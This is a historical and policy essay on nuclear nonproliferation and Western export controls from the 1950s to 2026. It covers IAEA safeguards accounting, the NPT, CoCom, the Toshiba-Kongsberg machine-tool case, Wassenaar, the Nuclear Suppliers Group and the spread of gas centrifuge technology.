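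The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that "Atoms for Peace", as the programme came to be called, was also meant to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks, to draw public attention away from the weapons, and to shape the postwar order. Several founders of the nuclear system doubted that anyone could prevent the spread of the bomb. American weapons production didn't slow down. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the combined American and Soviet arsenals grew from just over 100 bombs in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

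Soviet diplomats made the most obvious objection in 1954. Power reactors produce plutonium, they pointed out, so spreading reactors would spread bomb material too.

### Supply agreements and the founding of the IAEA

Eisenhower's proposal required a new law, because the McMahon Act of 1946 still forbade the sharing. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private American companies own reactors and let the government trade with countries that signed an "agreement for cooperation". Each country had to guarantee that it would not use the material for weapons or any other military purpose, or pass it on without permission. Congress had not made the declaration about international safeguards that the 1946 Act required before sharing, so it dropped that condition and accepted separate promises from each buyer, with American rights to check.

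Turkey signed the first such agreement in 1955, and dozens of countries followed. A typical early agreement let a country lease up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235 for a research reactor, in fuel enriched to no more than 20 percent, which was too little and too dilute for a bomb. At a UN conference in Geneva in August 1955, governments published a great deal of reactor science that they had kept secret a year earlier.

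Governments approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957. The agency, based in Vienna, had two competing jobs: to spread the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it could, that its help did not serve a military purpose. On paper, its inspectors had wide powers, including access at all times to places and people connected with the material the agency supplied. If a state broke the rules, the agency's Board could report it to the UN Security Council.

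But the agency had little to inspect because Eisenhower's common pool of fuel stayed small. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, and most buyers preferred to deal directly with a supplier. American officials could see an advantage in those direct deals. In a 1957 National Security Council report, quoted in Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), they predicted that American pre-eminence in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards.

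The agency adopted its first general inspection rules in 1961, for small reactors, and extended them over the next seven years to large reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories. The rules covered only the plants or fuel that a state had placed under them. If that state built another reactor next door on its own, the agency had no right to enter it.

Inspection of nationally owned plants was a version of what the experts of 1946 had rejected. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) traces how governments moved to it from international ownership to protect their sovereignty. Officials knew the system was weaker but preferred it to none. The comparison with 1946 is a little unfair, since the stronger plan never had a chance of adoption. Even so, the inspectors of the 1960s still faced the problem Oppenheimer's group had described, which was that a plant could be entirely legal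 until its owner decided to misuse it.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened for signature on 1 July 1968 turned these separate promises into a general bargain. It defined a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant those three countries plus France and China.

Under Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear-weapon states promised not to transfer nuclear weapons or help others get them, and every other party promised not to make or acquire them. Under Article III, the states without nuclear weapons accepted IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, including those at facilities they built themselves. It also barred all parties from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to these states unless safeguards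 would cover the material. In return, Article IV recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promised the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI committed all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament but set no deadline. Article X let a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

Many people describe the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a trade in which most countries gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and disarmament. Historians writing in H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), a scholarly review forum, argue that Washington and Moscow colluded to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The two accounts are largely compatible. Both superpowers wanted to restrict everyone else, and Article IV, which promised access to civilian technology, helped persuade other countries to accept the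 restriction.

West Germany, Japan and Italy, which had advanced nuclear industries but no bombs, worried that foreign inspectors would slow their plants and steal their commercial secrets while American firms escaped inspection. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, and Britain did the same. The industrial states still insisted on limiting what inspectors could do. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970, a committee of about fifty governments wrote those limits into a model agreement over 1970 and 1971. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

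### How safeguards work

The IAEA published the model agreement in 1972 as document INFCIRC/153. Its aim is to detect any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material promptly, and to deter diversion through the risk of getting caught. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking material out of its own plant and can only alert other governments before the material becomes a bomb.

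A state first sends the agency a full list of its nuclear material and the design of each plant that handles it. The agency uses the designs to choose "strategic points", the places where measurements or cameras will reveal most about the flow of material. It also divides plants into accounting zones, and the operator measures everything that enters or leaves each zone. The state keeps the accounts and reports any changes monthly.

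From time to time the operator measures everything in the zone and compares the result with the books. The difference is called "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, adds 1,000 and ships 980. The books then show 120 kilograms. If the operator finds 112, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 8 kilograms. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck inside the pipes, or the instruments may be slightly off.

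Measurement error is a serious problem in a large plant. Suppose the standard error of the whole balance is 10 kilograms, or 1 percent of the plutonium that passed through. An agency that accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm has a 95 percent chance of catching a loss only if the loss is at least about 3.3 times the standard error, or 33 kilograms, which is enough for roughly four bombs. Reactors are much easier to watch because their fuel comes in solid, numbered assemblies that an inspector can count.

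Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. After counting the fuel in a store, an inspector can close the store with a seal that shows tampering, and so doesn't have to count all the fuel again on the next visit. A camera over a cooling pond takes pictures at set intervals so that an operator can't remove used fuel unobserved.

Inspectors visit to compare the books with the reports, measure samples, check the seals and collect the recordings. The 1972 agreement sets a maximum for this work but no minimum. Each reactor adds 50 inspector-days a year to a country's maximum. A plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent adds 30 × √E days, where E is its stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in kilograms, with uranium adjusted for enrichment. The plant in the example, which handles about 1,000 kilograms a year, would add about 950 days. The state usually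 gets at least 24 hours' notice, and often a week, though inspectors may make some visits unannounced.

The agreement does not define how much material is "significant". The agency set the amounts in the late 1970s, with advice from an expert group, and set a target for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection target |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
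| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Unused uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a first bomb. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the agency's figure of 8 kilograms allows for losses in manufacture. The agency based its detection targets on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Used fuel must first be reprocessed, which takes a month or more, and low-enriched uranium must be enriched further. But the agency estimates that a state could make parts from plutonium metal in seven to ten days, so an inspector who met the one-month target might still be too late.

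### What inspectors could not see

These measures verify only what a state declares, so the accounts can balance at every declared plant while the state builds a bomb elsewhere. The 1972 agreement required a state to put all its material under safeguards, and it let the agency ask for a "special inspection" if it lacked adequate information. In practice, routine inspectors visited only the strategic points. The agency first demanded a special inspection of undeclared sites in 1993, in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

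Iraq, a party to the treaty, exploited this gap. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued enrichment in secret, partly in buildings at the same research centre where inspectors were checking declared fuel. According to Miller, Iraq was only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. American intelligence had also misjudged Iraq's route to a bomb. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme and thought that an Iraqi bomb would depend on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor.

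North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not notify the agency of its reactors until 1992. By then, according to agency analysis cited by Miller, it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Governments answered these failures with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

### Did peaceful help spread the bomb?

The evidence here comes mainly from two statistical studies whose results appear to be opposite. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries receiving peaceful assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. Even help that suppliers thought harmless, such as training scientists, raised the risk, and Fuhrmann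 concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, the 2008 dissertation behind the article, Fuhrmann counted, for each year, the agreements that had so far entitled a country to nuclear material, technology or knowledge. He then estimated how the count affected the "hazard", the chance that a country with no weapons programme would start one, controlling for factors including wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and democracy. Each extra agreement raised the hazard by 11 percent. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, when its programme began, and Fuhrmann puts the resulting increase at 88 percent. He appears to have added eight increases of 11 percent, but the effects multiply in the kind of model he used, which would make the increase about 130 percent.

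His examples show how the help might work. The Soviet Union trained perhaps 300 North Korean nuclear scientists and finished a research reactor for them in 1965, and North Korea drew on that training when it built a plutonium reactor in the 1980s. American assistance gave South African engineers skill and confidence that later contributed to a weapons programme. In both cases the supplier provided tacit knowledge, which it couldn't take back or seal.

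Miller asked whether nuclear energy programmes in particular have this effect. He counted a country as having one if it had a power reactor running or under construction, and left out research reactors. From 1954 to 2000, the chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year was 0.17 percent for countries with a working power reactor and 0.25 percent for those without. When he included countries with reactors under construction, the chance was higher with an energy programme (0.51 percent) than without one (0.20 percent), though the difference just missed statistical significance. He then ran nine models, six of which controlled for wealth and industry or for political conditions. In seven of the nine, the estimated risk was lower with an energy programme, but no model found a clear effect.

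Having an energy programme didn't help countries much in finishing a bomb either. Of the countries that sought one after 1954, four out of nine with energy programmes succeeded, compared with three out of eight without. This result depends heavily on how North Korea is classified. If Miller had counted it as having an energy programme, the success rates would have been 50 percent for countries with programmes and about 29 percent for those without. Other scholars' lists of weapons programmes, however, show no such advantage.

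Miller argues that power reactors make a country easier to watch and punish, because foreign suppliers and inspectors visit and sanctions can cut off the fuel. In 2017 only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while thirty-one ran nuclear power programmes. A government that only wants a bomb may do better to build no power stations and hide its weapons programme, as Iraq did.

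Miller's percentages are less precise than they look because they correspond to only 15 weapons programmes, four of which began in countries with a reactor running or under construction. Reclassifying one or two countries would change the results noticeably, and Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power. His stronger evidence is that 28 countries with energy programmes never pursued weapons.

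Fuhrmann's result has a different weakness, because a government already interested in nuclear weapons has an extra reason to sign nuclear agreements. He removed countries from the data once their weapons programmes began, but that leaves in any earlier years when leaders were privately keeping the option open. His dissertation found that states pursuing weapons were more likely to receive civilian help. Also, several of the countries with the most agreements, including Germany, Japan, Italy and Belgium, are on neither of the lists of weapons programmes he used.

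The two studies also measure different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Such a country could gain trained people and perhaps a research reactor without depending on foreign fuel. India's 1974 test relied on a research reactor, which Miller's study does not count as an energy programme on its own. It is quite possible that early training and research help made weapons more likely, while a working power industry later gave countries more to lose by pursuing them.

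Neither study can show what would have happened if the United States had kept the McMahon Act. The Soviet Union, Britain, Canada and France were all offering nuclear help abroad by the late 1950s. An American refusal would have sent many buyers to them, on whatever conditions those suppliers set.

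## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949–1994

In 1949, the year of the first Soviet atomic test, the United States began organising its allies to keep strategic goods from the communist countries. It needed their help because Western Europe and Japan would soon make many of the goods the Soviet Union wanted. The allies coordinated their embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which lasted until 1994.

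### How CoCom worked

CoCom's members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and, from 1989, Australia. Their delegates met in Paris under a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty, because several governments didn't want to advertise that they were discriminating against Soviet trade. In the early years the lists of banned goods mostly followed American wishes because, as Bown notes in *The Return of Export Controls* (2023), Europe and Japan were still rebuilding and depended on American aid.

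CoCom kept separate lists for nuclear items, munitions and dual-use goods, according to Ford's *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022). Every member had to agree before an item was added or removed. The U.S. National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, which examined CoCom in 1987, defended this rule for additions but not for removals. One country could keep an item on the list after the others had stopped believing in the control, and they might then enforce it half-heartedly.

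A firm that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc for civilian use applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it usually had to ask the committee for an exception, which required every member's consent. The United States made most of these requests. Other members suspected that Washington was helping American firms enter the market first, while Americans took the number of requests as proof that they followed the rules more strictly. The panel looked for evidence that the United States had abused the process and found none.

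CoCom could not enforce its own controls. Each member state issued its own licences and prosecuted its own firms, and in some of them the law covered only products, not technical data. Sales to non-member countries were the weakest point. A CoCom government could ask the importing country to certify that it would not pass the goods on, but few members investigated the buyers.

### The lists grow

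CoCom worked fairly well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list of militarily significant goods. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, traces how American controls spread beyond such goods. The Soviet army drew on the same factories as civilians did. The units that invaded Afghanistan in 1979 used trucks built with Western equipment at the Kama River plant, which Western governments had treated as a civilian project.

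Presidents Carter and Reagan also restricted exports to punish Moscow for political conduct, including the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. Members of Congress publicised any sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet military, so officials had good reason to leave doubtful items on the list. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

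CoCom also relaxed some controls. It had treated China more harshly than the Soviet Union before 1972, but by 1983 it classed China as a "friendly, nonaligned country" and gave it easier terms. The list review that ended in 1985 lifted controls on less powerful computers but added them for certain machine tools, dry docks, robots, chipmaking equipment and software.

### From products to know-how

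In 1976 a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, chaired by J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, proposed a different basis for the controls in *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, better known as the Bucy Report. Four subcommittees, on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, agreed that the controls should focus on protecting design and manufacturing know-how. They thought a buyer would rarely learn how to make a product by taking it apart, but a supplier that built a factory, trained the staff and answered their questions for several years would permanently transfer nearly all of its know-how.

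Bucy's task force ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. Factories handed over ready to run came first, followed by licences that included extensive teaching. Trade exhibits came last, just below products sold without maintenance data. The task force therefore wanted to lift controls on most products with no direct military importance and concentrate on transfers that involved teaching. It made an exception for "keystone" equipment, the one special machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. It also advised the government not to rely on buyers' promises about how they would use know-how or manufacturing equipment.

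The aim was to preserve lead time, and the report explained how a lead shrinks. When two countries are improving the same technique in small steps, the follower gains on the leader even without direct help, because it learns from its own practice and from what has become common knowledge. In that case, the leader can release the technology once the gap is small. But if the leader has jumped to a new technique, it should not transfer any of the key elements, because few people understand them yet and the follower may need years to make the same jump.

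This advice helped to widen American controls, although it should have shortened the control list. A shorter list suited the task force's industrial members, whose companies sold many of the products that would have been freed. The Defense Department drew up a Military Critical Technologies List covering fifteen broad areas, then pressed the other CoCom members to adopt similar controls. Know-how is harder to divide into civilian and military than products are. Bucy's group had itself argued that even commercial computers could merit control, because their widespread use would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology.

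### What the Soviets obtained

By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers worldwide were collecting technology, including some sixty near Silicon Valley and a hundred in Tokyo. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that American intelligence had identified more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents that Soviet agents acquired in the five years to 1982. According to the CIA, the Soviets equipped Zelenograd, their equivalent of Silicon Valley, "literally from scratch" with Western technology. These totals reflect the Soviets' effort rather than how much they learned, and many of the documents were unclassified.

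The Soviets also bought a good deal of technology with permission. During the détente of the 1970s, exceptions to the embargo rose into the thousands each year. The Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their missiles. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its allies did too, and some members ignored the committee.

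### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The most famous breach of the embargo concerned submarine propellers. A smoothly cut propeller makes less noise, so the submarine is harder to find. In about 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, approached Toshiba Machine through Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics company Toshiba Corporation held 50.8 percent, had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment.

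According to the King's College London case study *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the Soviets ordered four milling machines for $17.4 million in April 1981. Each was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes, could shape a propeller thirty feet across, and moved its cutting tools along nine axes at once under computer control. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controllers and software, installed them in Leningrad and signed a five-year service agreement. In April 1983 the Soviets ordered four five-axis machines for $10.7 million, which also went to Leningrad.

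CoCom prohibited selling the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian plant, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian ministry that its controllers were for this simpler machine. Both ministries approved the exports. The second set of machines was passed off as drilling equipment. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* reports that a New York law firm hired by Toshiba Corporation to investigate found that employees had silenced whistle-blowers and burned records.

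Accounts differ on how the sale was discovered. In one version, an employee of Wako Koeki tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then reported the sale to CoCom. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's memoir, dates the first intelligence to 1986. American officials took it to the Japanese government, which denied the charge at least twice, relying partly on information from Toshiba. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987. Japan admitted the violation only after the story had reached the American press.

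The machines' effect on Soviet submarines is much less certain than the sale itself. Some people claimed that the submarines became twenty times quieter, and estimates of the damage to the American navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. But the Soviets had installed only two of the machines by the end of 1983, and American officials contradicted one another on whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale (Los Angeles Times, *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*). The Norwegian police also found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviets 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*). So even if Western machines did make the submarines quieter, they may not have been Toshiba's. The CIA officer adds that people in the Defense Department were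 leaking his agency's findings to argue for more submarine funding, which is a reason to distrust the higher estimates.

Congress had few such doubts. On 1 July 1987 nine of its members smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate voted to ban Toshiba's products for up to five years. The Reagan administration opposed sanctions, partly on the grounds that the parent company had known nothing, and preferred to work with Japan and Norway on better controls. In August the CIA told officials that it had strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation itself had been sending microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979, an allegation the Japanese government also denied.

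Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company perhaps $100 million in sales. A court fined the company only $15,000. Japan also changed its law to let the trade ministry restrict exports for reasons of international security. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

The American trade act of August 1988 punished Toshiba and Kongsberg only mildly, because the American military needed some of their products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missile. For future violations, the act allowed import bans and let the Attorney General sue a foreign firm for the cost of restoring America's military position. In the Toshiba case, one estimate put the cost of new submarine-tracking equipment at $8 billion. Bown points out that heavier penalties gave allies more reason to veto additions to the embargo list, which any member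 could do.

### Quarrels among allies

The United States had already angered its allies by applying American law to their firms. GAO's *Export Controls* reported in 1979 that the other CoCom governments were unhappy with how slowly the United States made decisions and how inflexible it was about what to control. The worst dispute followed the declaration of martial law in Poland in 1981. Reagan restricted exports to the Soviet Union and extended the restrictions to European companies using American technology to help build a gas pipeline from Siberia. Margaret Thatcher, usually his closest ally, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their firms to ignore the order and fulfil their contracts, and the Soviet Union hardly suffered.

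The pipeline dispute, which Lind and Mastanduno treat as evidence that embargoes strain alliances, is better evidence against adding political punishments to an embargo. CoCom restricted goods for their military value, whereas Reagan was punishing Soviet behaviour with controls his allies had never accepted. The National Academies panel found that no CoCom member had seriously challenged the principle of keeping militarily useful technology from Moscow. In January 1982, while the pipeline dispute was building, CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years, and members later tightened their licensing and enforcement.

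A few months before the Toshiba scandal, the panel published its judgement that the improved CoCom was "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". The police investigations that followed the scandal suggest that the panel overrated CoCom's enforcement.

### Did the embargo work?

Officials and outside experts tried several times to measure how far the Soviet Union lagged.

| Who made the estimate | Period | Field | Western or American lead |
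|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain, Defense Department | 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| Defense Department, from KGB documents | Mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
| Defense Department, from KGB documents | Mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |
| CIA | 1986 | Semiconductors | 8–9 years |
| National Academies panel | 1987 | Technology in general | 5–10 years |

Mountain directed the Pentagon's export-control work, so he had reason to think well of it. He claimed only that controls had contributed to a lead of two to five years, so the delay caused by the embargo would be some unknown part of that.

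The other estimates are hard to reconcile. The Pentagon based its later figures on the "Farewell" documents from inside the KGB's technology directorate, and concluded that Soviet collection had cut the American lead by about six years in a decade. Yet its figure for the mid-1980s was only about half of the CIA's for 1986. The estimators probably measured different things, such as the best chip in a laboratory and the chips a factory could mass-produce. The difference between their estimates is as large as any delay the embargo could plausibly have caused.

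The economist Philip Hanson, whose 1981 book is a standard work on Soviet use of Western technology, judged that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviets put integrated circuits into weapons faster than expected. This finding also supports Hanson's judgment, although it is usually taken as evidence that the embargo failed. If access to Western chips sped up Soviet weapons development, a tighter embargo would have slowed it.

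Defense Department studies estimated that access to the denied technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year and require the United States to spend a further $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to keep up, the Los Angeles Times reported in *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Each end of the American range is exactly 14.6 times the corresponding Soviet figure. The studies seem to have multiplied the Soviet saving by a fixed ratio, so the American range isn't independent evidence.

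The rival explanation is that the Soviet Union held itself back. Factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing an unfamiliar process meant risking a shortfall for little reward. Suppliers in other industries often couldn't provide the right parts. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues that the Soviet policy of copying Western chips guaranteed backwardness, because by the time engineers had reproduced a Western plant, the West had moved on. Lind and Mastanduno largely accept the view that the embargo mattered much less than the country's limited ability to absorb new technology.

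The Bucy task force had believed the opposite. It said that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had clear goals, competent specialists and an adequate industrial base, so they could learn well from anyone willing to teach them. Its theory also suggests an answer to the absorption argument. The Soviets may have struggled with stolen machines because the embargo stopped Western firms from training them.

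A lack of teachers can't explain the whole problem, at least in civilian industry. Western companies openly sold the Soviets chemical equipment and explained how to use it, yet Hanson found that the Soviets remained dependent on imports in that industry too. Managers at one plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and the number of turns.

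The armed forces, unlike civilian industry, had first call on money, equipment and the best engineers, and were reasonably good at innovation. They could also benefit from an imported machine without learning how to build one. The Leningrad shipyard needed only to run its milling machines, and Kongsberg had agreed to service them. For goods like these, an embargo can matter even if the buyer's economy is poor at absorbing technology. Most likely, CoCom delayed some Soviet weapons by a few years and had little to do with the wider backwardness of Soviet industry. Smuggling, espionage and, to a lesser extent, the exceptions that members granted one another weakened the embargo, but its members ended it for a different reason.

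### The Wassenaar Arrangement

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, CoCom's members saw no reason to keep organising their export controls against it, and they disbanded the committee in 1994. Two years later they and other countries, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States had been reluctant to admit Russia. According to Ford, Russia overcame this objection by agreeing not to sell Iran equipment for plutonium reprocessing.

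Wassenaar now has 42 members, not including China. The members agree by consensus on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and tell one another about certain exports. Each government then decides whether to approve a sale, and no other member can veto it. The arrangement names no target country, though its founders had states such as Iran and North Korea in mind. In Gallagher and her colleagues' terms, an alliance against an adversary had become a group of suppliers. Russia, the former adversary, joined without accepting any inspection of how it used what it bought.

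Since the lists need consensus, Russia can also block additions to them. Wassenaar and the other control regimes still made some changes in 2024, though the European Commission (2025) described them as few and blamed Russia's behaviour. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the lists again that year. Helder (2025), in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, therefore slightly overstates the obstruction in saying that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

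European governments have worked around the veto. In May 2025 the EU's member states accepted additional control commitments among themselves, and in September the Commission used these to add quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips to the EU's own list. The member states accepted further commitments in April 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the list published that November extends the controls to some less powerful data-centre chips and more chipmaking equipment. Each EU country still issues its own licences, as CoCom's members did.

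## Nuclear suppliers and the gas centrifuge, 1960–2026

CoCom's members gave up their embargo after the Soviet bloc collapsed. Nuclear suppliers had no comparable reason to end their controls, which became harder to maintain from about 1960 because of a new method of enriching uranium, the gas centrifuge.

The early controls had depended on enrichment plants having to be big. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, gives these figures in a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). Few countries could afford such a plant, and it would have been very hard to hide. A gas centrifuge separates the isotopes by spinning uranium in gas form. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a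 few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

In February 1960 Union Carbide, which ran Oak Ridge, warned the Atomic Energy Commission that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for the older method, and would be hard to detect in an industrial country. The National Security Archive (2012), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, released this report and described a revised version from 1964. Both versions estimated how many years different kinds of country would need.

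| Kind of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, if it knew of American work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

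By the 1964 figures, the government's own contractor expected that keeping American work secret would delay an industrial country by only three years and an intermediate one by two. These estimates were partly guesswork, since in 1960 nobody was known to have run even two centrifuges connected together.

### A gentlemen's agreement

The United States first tried simply to block sales. In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three small centrifuges from a West German firm. The Allied occupation authorities still controlled such exports, and their security board rejected the sale that November at American urging. Burr (2015) found that American officials wanted to hide their part in the decision from the Brazilians. Brazil got the machines a few years later, after the occupation had ended. By 1960 a State Department expert considered them slightly obsolete and no great concern.

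By then West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges openly, because they wanted to make their own reactor fuel rather than depend on American supplies. The Atomic Energy Commission thought the German programme was the most advanced in the world, and one of its officials estimated that another 20 to 30 countries had the skills to develop centrifuges. Classifying American research would achieve little if the Germans went on publishing theirs.

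The Commission's chairman, John McCone, doubted that anyone could control the technology but thought it was "worth trying". British experts pointed out that much of the research was already public, so a country could build inefficient centrifuges that still produced bomb material. Even so, the American, British, West German and Dutch governments agreed in 1960 and 1961 to classify their work. The Germans had insisted on confidential talks because they feared that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme. News of the talks leaked to a trade magazine and then reached the front page of the New York Times. According to Burr, the coverage made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world.

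The three European governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and their industrial partners founded Urenco the following year to sell enrichment services, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *tracking the technology*. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, about 15 years after the four governments had agreed to keep them secret.

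Pakistan got around the secrecy of centrifuge technology through espionage, but it also had to buy equipment, much of it dual-use, through secret procurement networks. The United States and its allies tried to slow the programme, but the National Security Archive calls the effort half-hearted because Cold War priorities came first. The controls therefore failed partly because the United States, which led the effort, chose not to press them.

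### India's test and the suppliers' lists

India's nuclear test in May 1974 exposed a weakness in buyers' promises of peaceful use. Canada and the United States had supplied India's nuclear program for peaceful purposes, and India called its explosion peaceful. The main suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Seven governments began meeting in London in 1975, and the group published its first guidelines in 1978. Working outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the group include France, a major exporter that did not join the treaty until 1992.

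The guidelines began with a "trigger list" of nuclear material, reactors and equipment made specially for nuclear use. To import anything on the list, the buyer's government must promise not to use it for nuclear explosives, including "peaceful" ones. It must also accept IAEA safeguards, protect the material from theft and get the supplier's consent before passing certain items on. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to buyers who would accept these conditions.

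In 1992 the group added a list of dual-use goods, such as certain machine tools and measuring instruments. Members should refuse to sell these if the risk that the buyer will divert them to a bomb programme is unacceptable. That year they also made "full-scope" safeguards a condition of new nuclear supply, so any state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state had to open all its nuclear activities to inspection, not just the imported plant. In 2004, after Khan's network came to light, the group adopted a "catch-all" rule that covers unlisted items when the exporter knows or suspects they are meant for weapons.

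The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including China, and its guidelines are not legally binding. It works much like the Wassenaar Arrangement, except that most of its conditions concern what happens after the sale.

### Kemp's case that supply controls no longer bind

All these lists are based on the assumption that a country seeking centrifuges must buy something that suppliers can refuse to sell. Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that this was no longer true. He wrote that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could cover.

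Kemp drew on interviews, the histories of national programmes, and secret studies by the American and British governments, and examined what it takes to build a centrifuge. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. The article's abstract refers to twenty countries, not programmes. Nextgov reported that 14 countries got centrifuges with only "a minimum of technical and human resources". Kemp thought many or most developing countries could now find those resources.

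A simple home-grown design took two years on average. In one of the fastest cases, by Kemp's account, a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people in the United States built a working group of connected centrifuges in 15 months in the early 1960s. But the team could draw on American industry, and it started from a Soviet design that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian scientist captured in the war, had helped develop and then described to American officials. The team's speed is therefore poor evidence of what a country without factories or informants could do.

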